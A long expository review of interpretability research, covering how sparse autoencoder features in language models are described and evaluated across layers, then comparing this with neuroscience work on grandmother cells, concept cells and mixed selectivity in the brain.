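Neurons may simply be the wrong things to describe, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find better ones. For each token, an SAE takes the layer's activations and computes a much longer list of feature activations. Each of these is a weighted sum of all the units in the layer plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

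loss = sum over units of (original − rebuilt)² + λ × sum of feature activations

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any token, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, for instance 64 out of about 16,000.

SAE features thus fall between units and populations, because each one draws on the whole layer but gets its own label. The training loss does not reward features for being easy to describe or for being used by the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well amplifying those features steered the models' text. The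 two rankings agreed weakly, at about 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement disappeared when they selected the features that most changed the models' confidence about the next word.

Some SAE features also fail to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. Ait Hou and Hwa looked at the GPT-2 features that were active on such words. In the first layer, 32 percent of these features responded about equally to both meanings. The share was 18 percent at layer 8 and 29 percent in the last layer, and an SAE with four times as many features did little better. One layer 8 feature, automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", was active on nearly half of all inputs and did not distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win".

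### Feature legibility by layer

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on features at different depths. It covers 50 features at each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. An AI agent wrote three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, which words the model favours when the feature is amplified, and how the two are connected.

To test the first description, a language model wrote new text that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two, so a description has to do well on both. The output score is the share of promoted words that the second description covers, weighted by effect size, minus a penalty if the description also covers words that the feature suppresses. A language model rated the connection from 1 to 5. The agent could then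 revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

| Layer | Input score, first draft | Input score, revised | Output score, first draft | Output score, revised | Connection, first draft | Connection, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 96% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 82% | 94% | 0.31 | 0.71 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 82% | 92% | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 18 | 80% | 91% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
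| 24 | 79% | 94% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The first-draft descriptions repeated the 2023 pattern, and their input scores fell from layer 0 to layer 24. Descriptions of late features failed mostly on near misses, which means they were too broad. Revision closed most of the gap. Input descriptions were still most reliable at layer 0, but layer 24 was only 2 points behind.

The revised scores are somewhat inflated, probably more so where the first draft was poor, because the agent revised against the same kind of test and kept its best attempt. Still, a feature with no accurate short description would be unlikely to reach 94 percent on newly written text, however often the agent tried. This is good evidence that a weak explainer can cause scores to decline with depth, and that a more persistent one largely removes the decline.

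He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *SAEExplainer*, that stronger explainer models write much better descriptions. They tested whether text written to fit a description activates the feature. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, scored 21 percent, while descriptions of the same features by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 40 and 39 percent. At a second layer, the score rose from 28 to 49 percent. The researchers also trained their own explainer, which takes a feature's direction as input, and its descriptions scored 46 percent at the first layer and 55 percent at the second.

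For example, GPT-5 described one feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person verbs that end in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate it. The trained explainer described the same feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles of that kind activated the feature about four times as strongly as the strongest passage recorded for it on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

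He and colleagues then ran their explainer at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. Its scores peaked 30 percent of the way through the model and dipped at 50 percent. Deeper in, the input score recovered and stayed above 80 percent, while the output score kept falling and was lowest 90 percent of the way through. This looks like the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result, where first-draft output scores were highest at layer 24, which is at about the same relative depth.

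He et al. scored a single description of each feature on both inputs and outputs, using an explainer they had trained on what activates a feature. Liu et al.'s agent wrote a separate description of each feature's output after examining the words that the feature promotes. The results are consistent if late features have a clear effect on the output that a description of their triggers leaves out.

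Mismatches between what activates a feature and what it promotes are common. Liu and colleagues had reliable descriptions of both for 215 features, and judged that the two had the same meaning for only 29 percent. One feature at layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. A feature at layer 0 responds to the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst", which have no evident link to it.

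The connection between trigger and effect was clearest at layer 24. Two researchers rated 40 of the connections without seeing the automatic ratings, and they agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail result on 38 and 37 of them. The connection may be clearer in late layers partly because few layers remain to transform the effect of a change, so the promoted words follow more directly from the feature.

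These results suggest two reasons why the 2023 study may have underestimated how interpretable late neurons are. The first is that, as OpenAI acknowledged, its method described what excites a neuron but not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or might be counting sentences. Some late neurons may have scored badly because they are better described by the words they promote. The second possible reason is that GPT-4 described their inputs poorly. This one has better support, because an agent was able to produce accurate input descriptions for the late features in Gemma 2 2B. But both arguments apply to neurons only by analogy with features, and neurons may really be harder to interpret.

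Most of these tests measure whether a feature is active, not how strongly, so they provide little information about weak responses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested those directly. They looked at five passages at a time, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree, and tried to pick out the one that did not activate it. On 56 features from four layers of a small model, they were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time on the strongest activations, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Weaker activations were harder to interpret, but accuracy on them was still well above chance. Results also varied by feature, with a third scoring above 80 percent and one in seven scoring below 30 percent.

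Published scores for features need as much caution as those for neurons. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's description and a short passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen found that in Neuronpedia's stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the token that activates a feature most strongly is nearly always in the exact centre of the passages that activate it. Using reconstructed marks, Chen also found that answering yes whenever the centre token is marked is correct 98 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the language models that read the descriptions.

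On ordinary text cut at random positions, where the centre provides no clue, Jev's predictions from the real descriptions correlated at 0.33 with the features' activity, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions are therefore informative, but a high score on the stored tests isn't good evidence that they are. Liu and colleagues tested their input descriptions on newly written text, where this shortcut isn't available.

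### Which layers hold the most abstract content

Good descriptions at layer 24 would be of limited use to an overseer if the abstract content were in other layers. On the indirect measures described earlier, such as the match with brain recordings, abstract content peaked between about 40 and 75 percent of a model's depth. The features Liu and colleagues inspected in Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. Those at layer 0 often captured word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and those at layer 6 captured associations between words. Layer 12 looked like a transition. Many features at layer 18, about 70 percent of the way through, had what they call deep semantic content, and layer 24 was closest to the output. Liu and colleagues judged the features qualitatively and knew which layer they were looking at, so this is weaker evidence than the scores.

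The influence of shared words, R, partly agrees with the other measures. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 to 0.45 within the first five of twelve layers, as one would expect if meaning replaced surface form early on. But R is lowest in the last layer, which is less abstract than the middle layers on the other measures. This may be because the last layers are predicting the word after "bank", and the likely next words differ between loans and rivers. A low R would then reflect different predictions, not a more abstract representation. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the overall similarity of activity between sentences, regardless of what they had in common, was lowest in the middle layers and partly recovered towards the end, which they attribute to late layers moving back towards the vocabulary.

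Layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has the lowest revised input score, which slightly supports the worry that interpretability weakens at the most abstract layers, if abstract content peaks around there. But that score is still 91 percent, and with 50 features per layer, a gap of a few points could be chance. In Gemma 2 9B, the dip came at 50 percent depth and was gone by 70 percent. Neither study found anything like a collapse in legibility where content is most abstract.

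A more serious limit is that both studies sampled features broadly. Liu and colleagues' examples concern things such as trucks, currencies and legal citations. Features that represent an intention to mislead, if a model has any, could be far harder to describe but too rare to affect a layer's average.

### Features that miss their own subject

A label can fit every passage that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may not activate on other passages of the same kind. Someone monitoring a "harmful requests" feature, for example, would want to know what share of harmful requests it detects. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature activates on passages similar to those that already activate it. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten more like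 them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. The test doesn't use the feature's label, so a bad label cannot lower the result.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79 percent of the new passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples themselves, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

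About 6 percent of the features that looked clearest missed at least half of what they seemed to detect. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the researchers had to discard most of the features they sampled. The discarded features were either active too rarely or stopped responding when the passage was shortened.

Training SAEs to be sparse is one known cause of such gaps. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate fewer features by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The mathematics feature then has an exception that its examples don't show. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger, which is a problem because researchers make SAEs larger to capture more specific content.

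### A different list from each training run

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts training from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if its weights pointed in nearly the same direction as its partner's. In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42 percent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger SAE of 131,000 features, only 30 percent were. Features found in only one run tended to be harder to describe, but some had excellent descriptions, so any single run misses features that a person could have understood.

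Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 SAEs on one middle layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. The unstable features were mostly rare and superficial. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features, whose descriptions mentioned phrases far more often. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

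Instability generally decreased with depth in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2, although some Pythia models departed from this pattern. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. By this measure, SAEs do better in the middle layers than at either end, and more abstract features are more reproducible.

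Reproducibility can also reveal problems that description scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features' automatic descriptions could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared from one run to the next.

Although individual unstable features rarely came back, together they occupied nearly the same region of the layer's activity in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activity built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features placed in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. When content is arranged like this, the individual features will differ from run to run, and only the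 plane as a whole will stay the same.

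## Recordings from single neurons and the grandmother-cell dispute

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders hope to split a layer's activity into features that each stand for one thing. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether the brain already works this way, with single neurons that stand for individual people and objects. The neurons in dispute sit at a late stage of processing and respond to very abstract content, so they bear directly on the premise that units become harder to interpret at later stages.

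### From gnostic units to distributed codes

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles, and proposed that each stage of the visual system builds its features from those of the stage before. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this idea in 1967. He pointed out that people notice faces, animals and objects rather than lines and edges, and reasoned that the last stage should contain cells that each represent one whole perception. He called these cells gnostic units, after the Greek word for knowledge. He also cited patients who lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing after brain damage. Konorski predicted that there would be cells for faces and limbs, and Charles Gross and colleagues soon found cells that respond to faces and hands in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the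 visual pathway.

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in about 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon removes the several thousand cells that represent a patient's mother, and the patient loses the concept of her. The surgeon then turns to the cells that represent grandmothers. The name caught on mostly as a way to mock the idea, and critics often took it to mean exactly one cell per person, although Lettvin's story had thousands.

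In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a more moderate version, which he called a neuron doctrine. He argued that only a small proportion of cells are active at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and that each active cell carries a lot of information. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell in 1890, and Barlow suggested a college of cardinals instead. In this report's terms, Barlow proposed a sparse code with legible units.

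Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the main alternative to grandmother cells, a distributed code, in 1986. By then the recordings seemed to support this theory. Most face cells in monkeys responded to several different faces, and their firing changed a good deal when the same head turned. Identifying a face required the activity of a group of such cells.

### Recording single cells in patients

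The evidence that revived the dispute came from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the brain tissue where they begin. If other tests don't locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes and monitor the patient in hospital, often for a week or two. Fine wires at the electrode tips pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of nearby cells, and software sorts the spikes by shape to identify which came from the same cell. The sorting is imperfect, so researchers sometimes count several cells as one unit.

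Doctors choose the sites for medical reasons. These sites often include the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*). This region receives the output of the visual pathway.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a hippocampal cell that fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. A cell in another patient fired to pictures of Halle Berry and also to her written name. Her written name looks nothing like a photograph of her, so visual appearance cannot explain the response. Researchers later found cells that responded to spoken names too, and they now call these cells concept cells. Because concept cells respond to the same person across such different inputs, their responses are among the most abstract recorded from single neurons.

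*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of this selectivity. Researchers could use the firing of such cells to work out which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph of that person. One hippocampal cell fired 45 percent of all its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge, a large share for one picture out of twelve. The label "Stonehenge" doesn't account for the other 55 percent, which came during the remaining pictures or between trials. Even this cell is only partly legible under the strict definition of a legible unit, which includes weak responses.

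The Aniston cell was also less exclusive than it first seemed. In an experiment the next day, it responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts how popular reports presented such cells as the long-lost grandmother cells, although Quian Quiroga did not think they were.

### How many cells per person, and how many people per cell

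No experiment can show a patient everyone they know, so researchers have to estimate statistically how many things a cell responds to. The usual estimates come from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), which defines a cell's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all the things a person knows that make the cell respond. If a person knows 10,000 things, a grandmother cell would have an *a* of 1/10,000, while a cell in a fully distributed code would have an *a* of about 1/2.

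Suppose a cell responds to *r* of *S* pictures, and that every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand. The probability of each value is then proportional to

a<sup>r</sup> × (1 − a)<sup>S − r</sup>

and the average estimate is (r + 1) ÷ (S + 2). For a cell that responds to none of 100 pictures, this is 1/102, or about 1 percent. So 100 pictures cannot reveal much about how selective a single cell is once it responds to fewer than one thing in a hundred. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the cells they had recorded at the same time. An average session had 42 cells and 88 pictures, which gives nearly 3,700 opportunities for a response.

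They applied this method to 1,425 units from 11 patients, and counted a response only if the cell's activity rose at least five standard deviations above its resting level. The most likely value of *a* was 0.23 percent, and the average was 0.54 percent. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the two values rose to 0.70 and 1.2 percent.

Two widely repeated figures follow from this:

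0.0023 × 1 billion cells ≈ 2.3 million cells for each thing

0.0054 × 10,000 to 30,000 things ≈ 50 to 150 things for each cell

The billion is a rough count of the cells in both medial temporal lobes, and 10,000 to 30,000 is an estimate of how many objects an adult can recognise. The claim that about 2 in 1,000 cells respond to any familiar thing comes from the estimate of cells per thing, which uses 0.23 percent for *a*. But the estimate of things per cell uses 0.54 percent. With 0.23 percent in both, each cell would respond to about 23 to 69 things, and with 0.54 percent in both, each thing would activate more than 5 million cells.

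A larger problem is the assumption that every cell has the same *a*. With an *a* of 0.54 percent, Waydo and colleagues expected about 16 cells in a typical session to respond to about 18 of the pictures. They found about 8 cells responding to 16 pictures. They considered the overall fit good, but half as many cells as expected responded to nearly as many pictures as expected. This would happen if a few cells respond to many things and most respond to almost nothing.

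Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found this in later recordings that used about 100 pictures. A single value of *a* fitted the data very badly, but a model with two groups of cells fitted the hippocampal data well. The first two rows below are their estimates, and the last two follow from them.

| | Responsive minority | Nearly silent majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hippocampal cells | 7% | 93% |
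| Things each cell responds to | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected responses to 100 pictures | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Things per cell, out of 10,000 to 30,000 | 260 to 780 | 10 to 30 |

Averaged over both groups, *a* is about 0.28 percent, so the estimate that 2 or 3 in 1,000 cells respond to each thing still holds. The estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell is wrong because it is far from the figure for either group. The minority accounts for about two thirds of all responses and more than nine in ten of the cells that respond to two or more pictures. Published examples of cells that respond to several people are therefore mostly of cells much less selective than a typical one.

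Other biases probably make the estimates too high. A similar electrode in the rat hippocampus has 120 to 140 cells within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five, and many of the rest may be silent. Experimenters also show pictures of people and places the patients know well, which are more likely to get a response. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound. One bias works in the other direction, since some recorded cells may not represent things at all. When the team left out half the unresponsive cells, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

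Estimates for monkeys are far higher, around 33 percent in one late visual area, but part of the gap comes from how the estimates are calculated. Magyar and Collins point out that the monkey figure uses a formula based on graded firing rates. For a cell that fires weakly to everything and very strongly to a few things, that formula mostly captures variation among the weak responses.

Researchers have seen very little of any concept cell's behaviour, which limits how well they can interpret it. A typical hippocampal cell may have 10 to 30 triggers, and an experiment with 100 pictures would usually include none of them. When it does include one, researchers label the cell from that trigger alone. They can test an artificial unit, by contrast, on a million pictures.

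### Bowers and his critics

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that such recordings made grandmother cells biologically plausible, and that neuroscientists kept rejecting a version of the theory that nobody held. He restates his version in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. In this version, a single cell responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person, object or word. It may also respond, more weakly, to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the cell's firing passes a threshold. A category can have several of these cells, and unfamiliar things have none.

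Bowers illustrated the point with a well-known model of reading that has one unit for each word. The word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". He argued that the "blue" unit responds to two words but codes for only one. A weak response to something else is therefore not evidence against a grandmother cell.

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. For example, the same reading model has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position. This layer is local for letters but distributed for words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit responds to many words. Plaut and McClelland also thought Bowers had confused the question of which cells become active with that of where the brain stores its knowledge.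 Removing the model's unit for "time" would remove its knowledge of that word, but recording activity alone could not reveal this.

They also objected to the evidence Bowers had cited from a monkey cell that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. It was the only such cell among 850. Showing that a cell responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything, and this cell might have responded to other faces, or to some feature of that face that none of the other 26 shared.

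Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* is a fraction of distinct things, so if each cell stood for exactly one, *a* would equal 1 divided by the number of things the person knows. An *a* of 0.2 percent would mean that people know only 500 things. Accounting for the nearly silent majority of cells that Magyar and Collins later identified would raise that number only to about 1,000.

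The calculation assumes that the cells cover everything a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues had raised another possibility, that the cells belong to a memory system that tracks perhaps a few hundred things at a time. An *a* of 0.2 percent would then be compatible with cells that each respond to one or a few things. The sparseness estimates are therefore evidence against Bowers only if the hippocampus stores everything a person can recognise. His claim was also mainly about visual recognition, and the hippocampus is the wrong region in which to test that.

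Plaut and McClelland's most basic objection was that "one thing" has no clear meaning. They asked whether Bowers had a cell for the particular piece of toast he ate one morning in February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from experience of other toast. A single cell for toast in general would not capture differences in bread, browning and butter that sometimes matter. If every remembered piece has its own cell, then recognising a new piece depends on many cells together, which is a distributed code.

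Bowers replied that a cell has to stand only for a class of things that the person treats as equivalent. McClelland needs a cell for one tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and the look of the particular flower comes from other cells active at every stage of the visual system. This answers the objection about the number of cells, but it also means that the full perception of the tulip depends on a pattern over many cells. Collins and Jin (2006) had reached a similar position in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, using information theory to show that a grandmother-cell code can be efficient, but only alongside other cells that represent the input in a distributed way.

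Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman also replied to Bowers in 2010. They distinguished the theory that each concept has a single cell from the theory that many cells each respond to only one concept. The first is almost certainly false, because researchers would have had almost no chance of finding the only Aniston cell among a billion. The second is practically impossible to prove, and some cells clearly respond to more than one person. Quian Quiroga later remarked that the dispute becomes a matter of definition if one says that the Aniston cell stands for "the two blonde actresses from *Friends*".

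In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that face cells in monkeys each respond to a face's position along one axis in a space of about 50 dimensions. They found that about 200 cells together could specify a face, and concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys had been looking at unfamiliar humans, and that no theory predicts dedicated cells for unfamiliar faces. He was right that the experiment could not test his theory. But it does show that cells in a late stage of the visual system can follow an exact rule that is hard to put into words, because each axis mixes many aspects of a face's shape and shading.

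People overseeing an AI system don't need to settle this dispute, because a unit can be interpretable without being a grandmother cell. One neuron fired to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, but a short description might still cover both.

### Two dimensions of a code

Plaut and McClelland also separated two properties that Bowers had partly combined. One is sparsity, the fraction of units that a given thing activates. The other, which they call perplexity (not the language-model measure of the same name), is how unrelated the things that activate a given unit are to one another. A code can have any combination of the two.

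| | Related triggers | Unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Few units active | A hippocampal cell that responds to two co-stars | A rat hippocampal cell that marks unconnected spots in two similar enclosures |
| Many units active | A face cell that responds to many similar faces | The dense codes that Bowers attributed to neural networks |

Legibility depends mainly on the second property. The rat's cells, for example, are active in very few places, but knowing where a cell fires in one enclosure doesn't help predict where it will fire in a nearly identical one.

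Plaut and McClelland denied that their approach requires dense codes whose units respond to unrelated things. They argued that networks learn whatever code suits the task, and that some tasks favour sparse codes. They cared less about whether individual cells made sense than about whether the population's patterns of activity reflected the similarities between things. They pointed to recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex in which similar objects produced similar patterns. Someone who reads a model's activity with population-level methods makes much the same assumption, that the pattern across units matters more than whether each unit makes sense.

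### Concept cells in recent recordings

When a concept cell responds to more than one thing, those things are usually connected. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the connection comes from the patient's own experience rather than from a general category. The Aniston cell that also responded to Kudrow did not respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast. Another cell responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* The connections can form quickly. After patients learned to associate two pictures, some cells that had responded to only one of them began responding to both.

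This limits how well the cells can be interpreted. Someone who labelled the second cell "characters from *Rocky*" would have wrongly predicted a response to Stallone. The connection is easy to understand after seeing the results but would be hard to predict without knowing the patient's history.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They reported cells in the hippocampus and amygdala that respond to faces with similar visual features, and suggested that some apparent conceptual links are really visual resemblances. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the group showed each picture only once and counted responses just two standard deviations above baseline, so many could be false positives. The responses also took about 438 milliseconds to appear, which is slow for visual perception. These criticisms are reasonable, though Quian Quiroga is not neutral, since he discovered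 concept cells. Resemblance could explain why a cell responds to two similar-looking actresses, but not why it responds to a written name.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, used written names to decide what counted as a concept cell. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients throughout a night. Of these, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 responded to exactly one. Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of what was in the picture. The other 228 may respond to the person or object, or to something about that particular picture.

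Concept cells made up 32 percent of selective units in the hippocampus and 43 percent in the amygdala, but only 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex, which passes information to the hippocampus. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala also fired more in the five seconds before a picture of their preferred item appeared, when patients were recalling that item from a story. Because patients could not yet see the picture, the response must have come from memory.

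Some of the brain's most abstract cells are therefore among its easiest to interpret. A short description, such as "responds to this person in pictures, in writing and in memory", covers responses to very different inputs. But the tests around the night used at most a dozen pictures, all chosen because some cell had responded to them, so a response to exactly one is weaker evidence of selectivity than it sounds. The 86 concept cells were also just 6 percent of the units recorded. Niediek and colleagues note that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified with the right picture, but nobody knows how many would.

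Memories of single events seem to involve few cells too. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, analysed recordings from patients who were judging whether they had already studied a picture. Across 736 hippocampal cells, average firing was the same for old and new pictures, but the strongest responses to old pictures were stronger than the strongest responses to new ones. This difference disappeared when they removed the top 0.25 percent of responses (about 180 of 72,538).

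The statistics are borderline, because chance would produce a gap this large in the hippocampus about 7 percent of the time if memory made no difference. The result was much clearer for pictures that had made a cell's firing jump when the patient first studied them. If the result holds up, it also reveals a risk in population-level methods, since averaging the activity of the whole hippocampus would have missed the signal. A weighted sum could find it, but only by giving most of the weight to the right few cells.

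The same region can also appear to use a distributed code. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports on models that used 721 cells from 24 patients to work out which of five categories a picture belonged to. The models drew on many of the cells, each informative only at certain moments. This doesn't contradict the work on concept cells, because a population can be sparse for individual people and distributed for broad categories, as with the letter units in the reading model.

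### Face cells that switch codes

All the descriptions so far assume that a cell's preferences stay fixed while the brain processes a picture. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that for many face cells they do not. They recorded from two face-selective areas in three monkeys, which saw 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. Each picture was summarised by 60 numbers that the researchers took from a late layer of AlexNet, and they modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of these:

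response = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

The weights give the cell's preferred axis, which points from pictures that drive it weakly to pictures that drive it strongly. In successive 20-millisecond windows, Shi and colleagues fitted one axis to the cell's responses to faces and another to its responses to objects.

Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes agreed, and both favoured face-like features. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axis changed across the population. In 62 percent of cells in one area and 57 percent in the other, it reversed direction along the main dimensions, so the faces that had driven a cell most now drove it least. The cells also became sensitive to finer details, and the population's activity became sparser and more useful for reconstructing the face the monkey had seen. Other objects did not cause this switch. In Caltech's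 *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi compares each cell's preferences to a ruler that changes partway through the measurement.

Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist quoted in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), thinks it could also reflect a change in how the monkey organises or consciously experiences the picture. Under either interpretation, a correct description of one of these cells has to specify when in the response each preference applies. Someone who averaged over the whole response would blend two opposite preferences, and could easily mistake a cell that followed two orderly rules in turn for an uninterpretable mixture.

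### Describing visual cells in words

Few neuroscientists have tested written descriptions of neurons the way interpretability researchers test descriptions of artificial units. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did so for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle stage. They could not show the monkeys enough pictures, so they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's responses. They ran 1.2 million pictures through the twin and collected the 15 that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. A language model turned captions of these pictures into a short description, an image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

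In both V1 and V4, 96 percent of cells responded more strongly to the best new picture than to 95 percent of natural pictures. Fewer than 9 percent responded that strongly to random pictures with the same adjustments for position, size and angle. Descriptions of what suppresses a cell worked for 98 percent of the V4 cells tested but only 57 percent of the V1 cells, perhaps because ordinary language has few words for fine patterns of light and dark. By this test, cells at the later stage, V4, were at least as easy to describe as cells at the earlier stage, V1.

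This resembles the results for image networks and shares their weakness of covering only the extremes of each cell's range. The test also used the best of several pictures per cell, and the twin's predictions instead of real recordings. V4 comes well before the stages where abstract content forms.

The interpretable cells in these studies respond to visible things that people already have words for, such as a texture or a famous actress. A task rule or a choice between two options may be harder to match with a single cell, and many cells in the prefrontal cortex, which handles rules and choices, have mixed selectivity.

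## Recordings from neural populations in brain areas that make decisions

Neuroscientists who record from the prefrontal cortex, a region central to rules and choices, have tended to focus on the cells they can explain. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued for studying the cells that are hard to explain. They found that cells that look disordered individually carry information about every aspect of an animal's task when read together. If this is typical, single cells in the region are hard to interpret, but the population as a whole may still be readable.

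### Information in combinations of cells

Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 prefrontal cells from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects, one after the other, from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, the experimenters tested its memory in one of two ways. In the recognition version, the monkey saw a second sequence and reported whether it matched the first. In the recall version, it saw several objects at once and had to look at the remembered two in the right order. Twelve sequences and two versions made 24 conditions, each defined by the first object, the second object and the version.

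Many cells responded to combinations of the task version and the two objects. To find out what such cells contribute, the researchers altered each cell's recorded responses so that its average activity was the same in both versions of the task, then tried to decode the version from all the cells together. They did the same for each object. All three could still be decoded, although no cell's average activity distinguished them any longer.

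Suppose cell 1 fires more in the recognition version of the task than in the recall version after one sequence, and less by the same amount after another. Its average firing rate is the same in both versions, so someone labelling cells individually might conclude that it has nothing to do with the version. But if cell 2 signals which sequence the monkey saw, the two cells together reveal the version. A weighted sum of the cells' responses cannot fully recover the version, because if every cell has the same average in both versions, so does any weighted sum. Recovering it requires interpreting cell 1's response according to the sequence that cell 2 signals.

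Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent ways it varies across conditions. Dimensionality was close to the maximum on correct trials and collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes. The objects were still decodable on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply failed to register them. The collapse is only correlated with the mistakes, and a lapse of attention could have caused both.

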